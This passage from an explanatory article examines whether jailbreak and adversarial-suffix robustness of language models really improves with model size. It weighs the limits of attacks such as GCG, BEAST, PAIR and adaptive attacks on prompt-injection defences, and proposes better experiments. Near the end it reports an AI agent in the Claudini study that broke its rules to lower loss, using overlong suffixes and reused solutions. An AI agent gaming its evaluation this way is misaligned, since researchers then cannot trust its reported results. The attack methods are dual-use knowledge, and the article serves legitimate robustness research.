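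Howe and colleagues also wanted to avoid results overfitted to specialised attacks. A highly tuned attack may exploit a peculiarity of one model, and a trend based on it might disappear with the next model family. *Claudini* offers some support for this concern, because the agent-designed attack that did best on Qwen2.5 was slightly worse than ordinary GCG on Llama 2.

A general-purpose attack can also bias comparisons between models. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that researchers developed existing attacks and their default settings on existing defences, so these may work poorly on new ones. GCG's usual settings date from experiments on models with about 7 billion parameters, so they may suit some model sizes better than others, even when researchers use them for every size.

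*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a post by Howe and colleagues about the first version of their study, acknowledges the main weakness of their approach, which is that real attackers are not limited to adding tokens at the end of the input. They wanted to study rephrased prompts, synonyms and attacks written by language models. The later version added BEAST, jailbreaks and other positions for the tokens, and the protection largely failed when the tokens were at the start.

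Restricting the set of attacks is therefore a sound way to measure how one kind of attack scales, but the conclusion should still name the attack. The claim that ten steps of GCG succeed less often on larger Qwen2.5 chat models is well supported, whereas the claim that larger models are more robust also covers attacks that nobody ran.

### Which limits can reverse a trend

An evaluation can fall short in four ways, with different consequences for a trend:

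| Limit | Example | Possible effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Ten steps of GCG instead of 500 | Usually changes the level and the gap, but can reverse the order |
| Optimiser | FGSM instead of PGD | Can create, remove or reverse a trend |
| Threat model | Suffixes only | Can reverse a trend |
| Adaptation | A generic attack on a special defence | Can reverse a trend if the defence varies with size |

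In the example with repeated tries, no budget could reverse the order, because every try was more likely to succeed against the small model. A reversal is possible if extra compute helps more against the large one. Under the formula that Howe and colleagues fitted, the odds of success grow as a power of attack compute $\kappa$. Suppose the odds are $0.1\,\kappa^{0.5}$ for a small model and $0.01\,\kappa$ for a large one:

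| Attack compute | Success on small model | Success on large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99% |

The large model looks safer in a short test and less safe in a long one. Most of the measured curves show the opposite pattern, though BEAST on the Spam task was an exception. Researchers can check this by running the same attack for longer, so budget is the easiest of the four limits to deal with.

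A weak optimiser is a more serious problem because more steps may not help. PGD can still fail after a thousand steps if the input gradient is misleading. If the attack misses the same share of adversarial inputs at every model size, the direction of the trend doesn't change. But Tan and colleagues suggested that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces, which would make GCG's search harder. If they are right, part of the measured benefit of size could come from GCG failing to find suffixes that exist.

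Allowing more kinds of attack can't make any model safer, but it can make some models much more vulnerable than others. An attack that depends on a model's ability to follow long examples may work best on the largest models, as many-shot jailbreaks do. Running GCG for longer would not reveal this, because GCG only changes a short suffix.

Adaptation matters most when the models have a defence that blocks the generic attack. MELON, one of the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues, checks for prompt injections by running an agent a second time with a different instruction. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how MELON worked and 95% when the attacker did. Such an increase might only raise the whole curve if models of every size had the same defence, but if only the larger models had it, researchers using a generic attack would attribute to size a protection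 that came from the defence and that an informed attacker could remove.

Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B more resistant to PAIR but easier to break with GCG, so which version looked safer depended on the attack. If a developer gives larger models more or different safety training, which model size looks safer could also depend on the attack.

### Experiments that would tell

The most direct test would measure how often the search fails at each model size. Researchers could give every model in a family the random-target task from *Claudini*, with a suffix longer than the target. They would first confirm that a solution exists for each model, for instance by writing the target into the suffix with an instruction to repeat it, since small models may not follow such an instruction. They could then run GCG from an ordinary start and measure how far it falls short of that solution. If the shortfall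 grew with size, GCG would probably exaggerate the robustness of large models. The brute-force test on GPT-2 described earlier is similar, but takes too much compute on large models.

A second experiment would run each attack at several budgets until more compute brought almost no further successes. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates each, and found that smaller budgets could make models look more robust than they were. If success rates still differed between model sizes after levelling off, that would be much better evidence for an effect of size than a gap after ten steps, though another optimiser might still do better.

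To check whether a scaling trend depends on the optimiser or the threat model, researchers could attack models of every size with several distinct methods and count an input as safe only if all of them fail, as AutoAttack does for images. The methods might include GCG, a relaxation attack, a gradient-free search, and prompts written by a language model, with the adversarial text in different positions. Researchers should also report the results for each attack separately. If the trend had the same direction under every attack, a single weak optimiser would be unlikely to explain it.

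Adaptive attacks used to be impractical for such a study because each needed an expert, but AI agents make them easier to repeat. Researchers could run a separate agent for each model size, with the same starting library, number of attempts and compute, and test the resulting attacks on new inputs. They would need strict rules. In one *Claudini* run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, trying many random seeds and starting from earlier solutions. This lowered its loss during development but didn't help on new requests.

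These tests would not separate the effect of model size from chance if each size had only one model. Howe and colleagues used a version of Pythia in which each size was trained once, so they could vary only the late checkpoint and the classifier's training. Several complete pretraining runs per size, each with different random starting weights, would show how much the trend depends on those weights.
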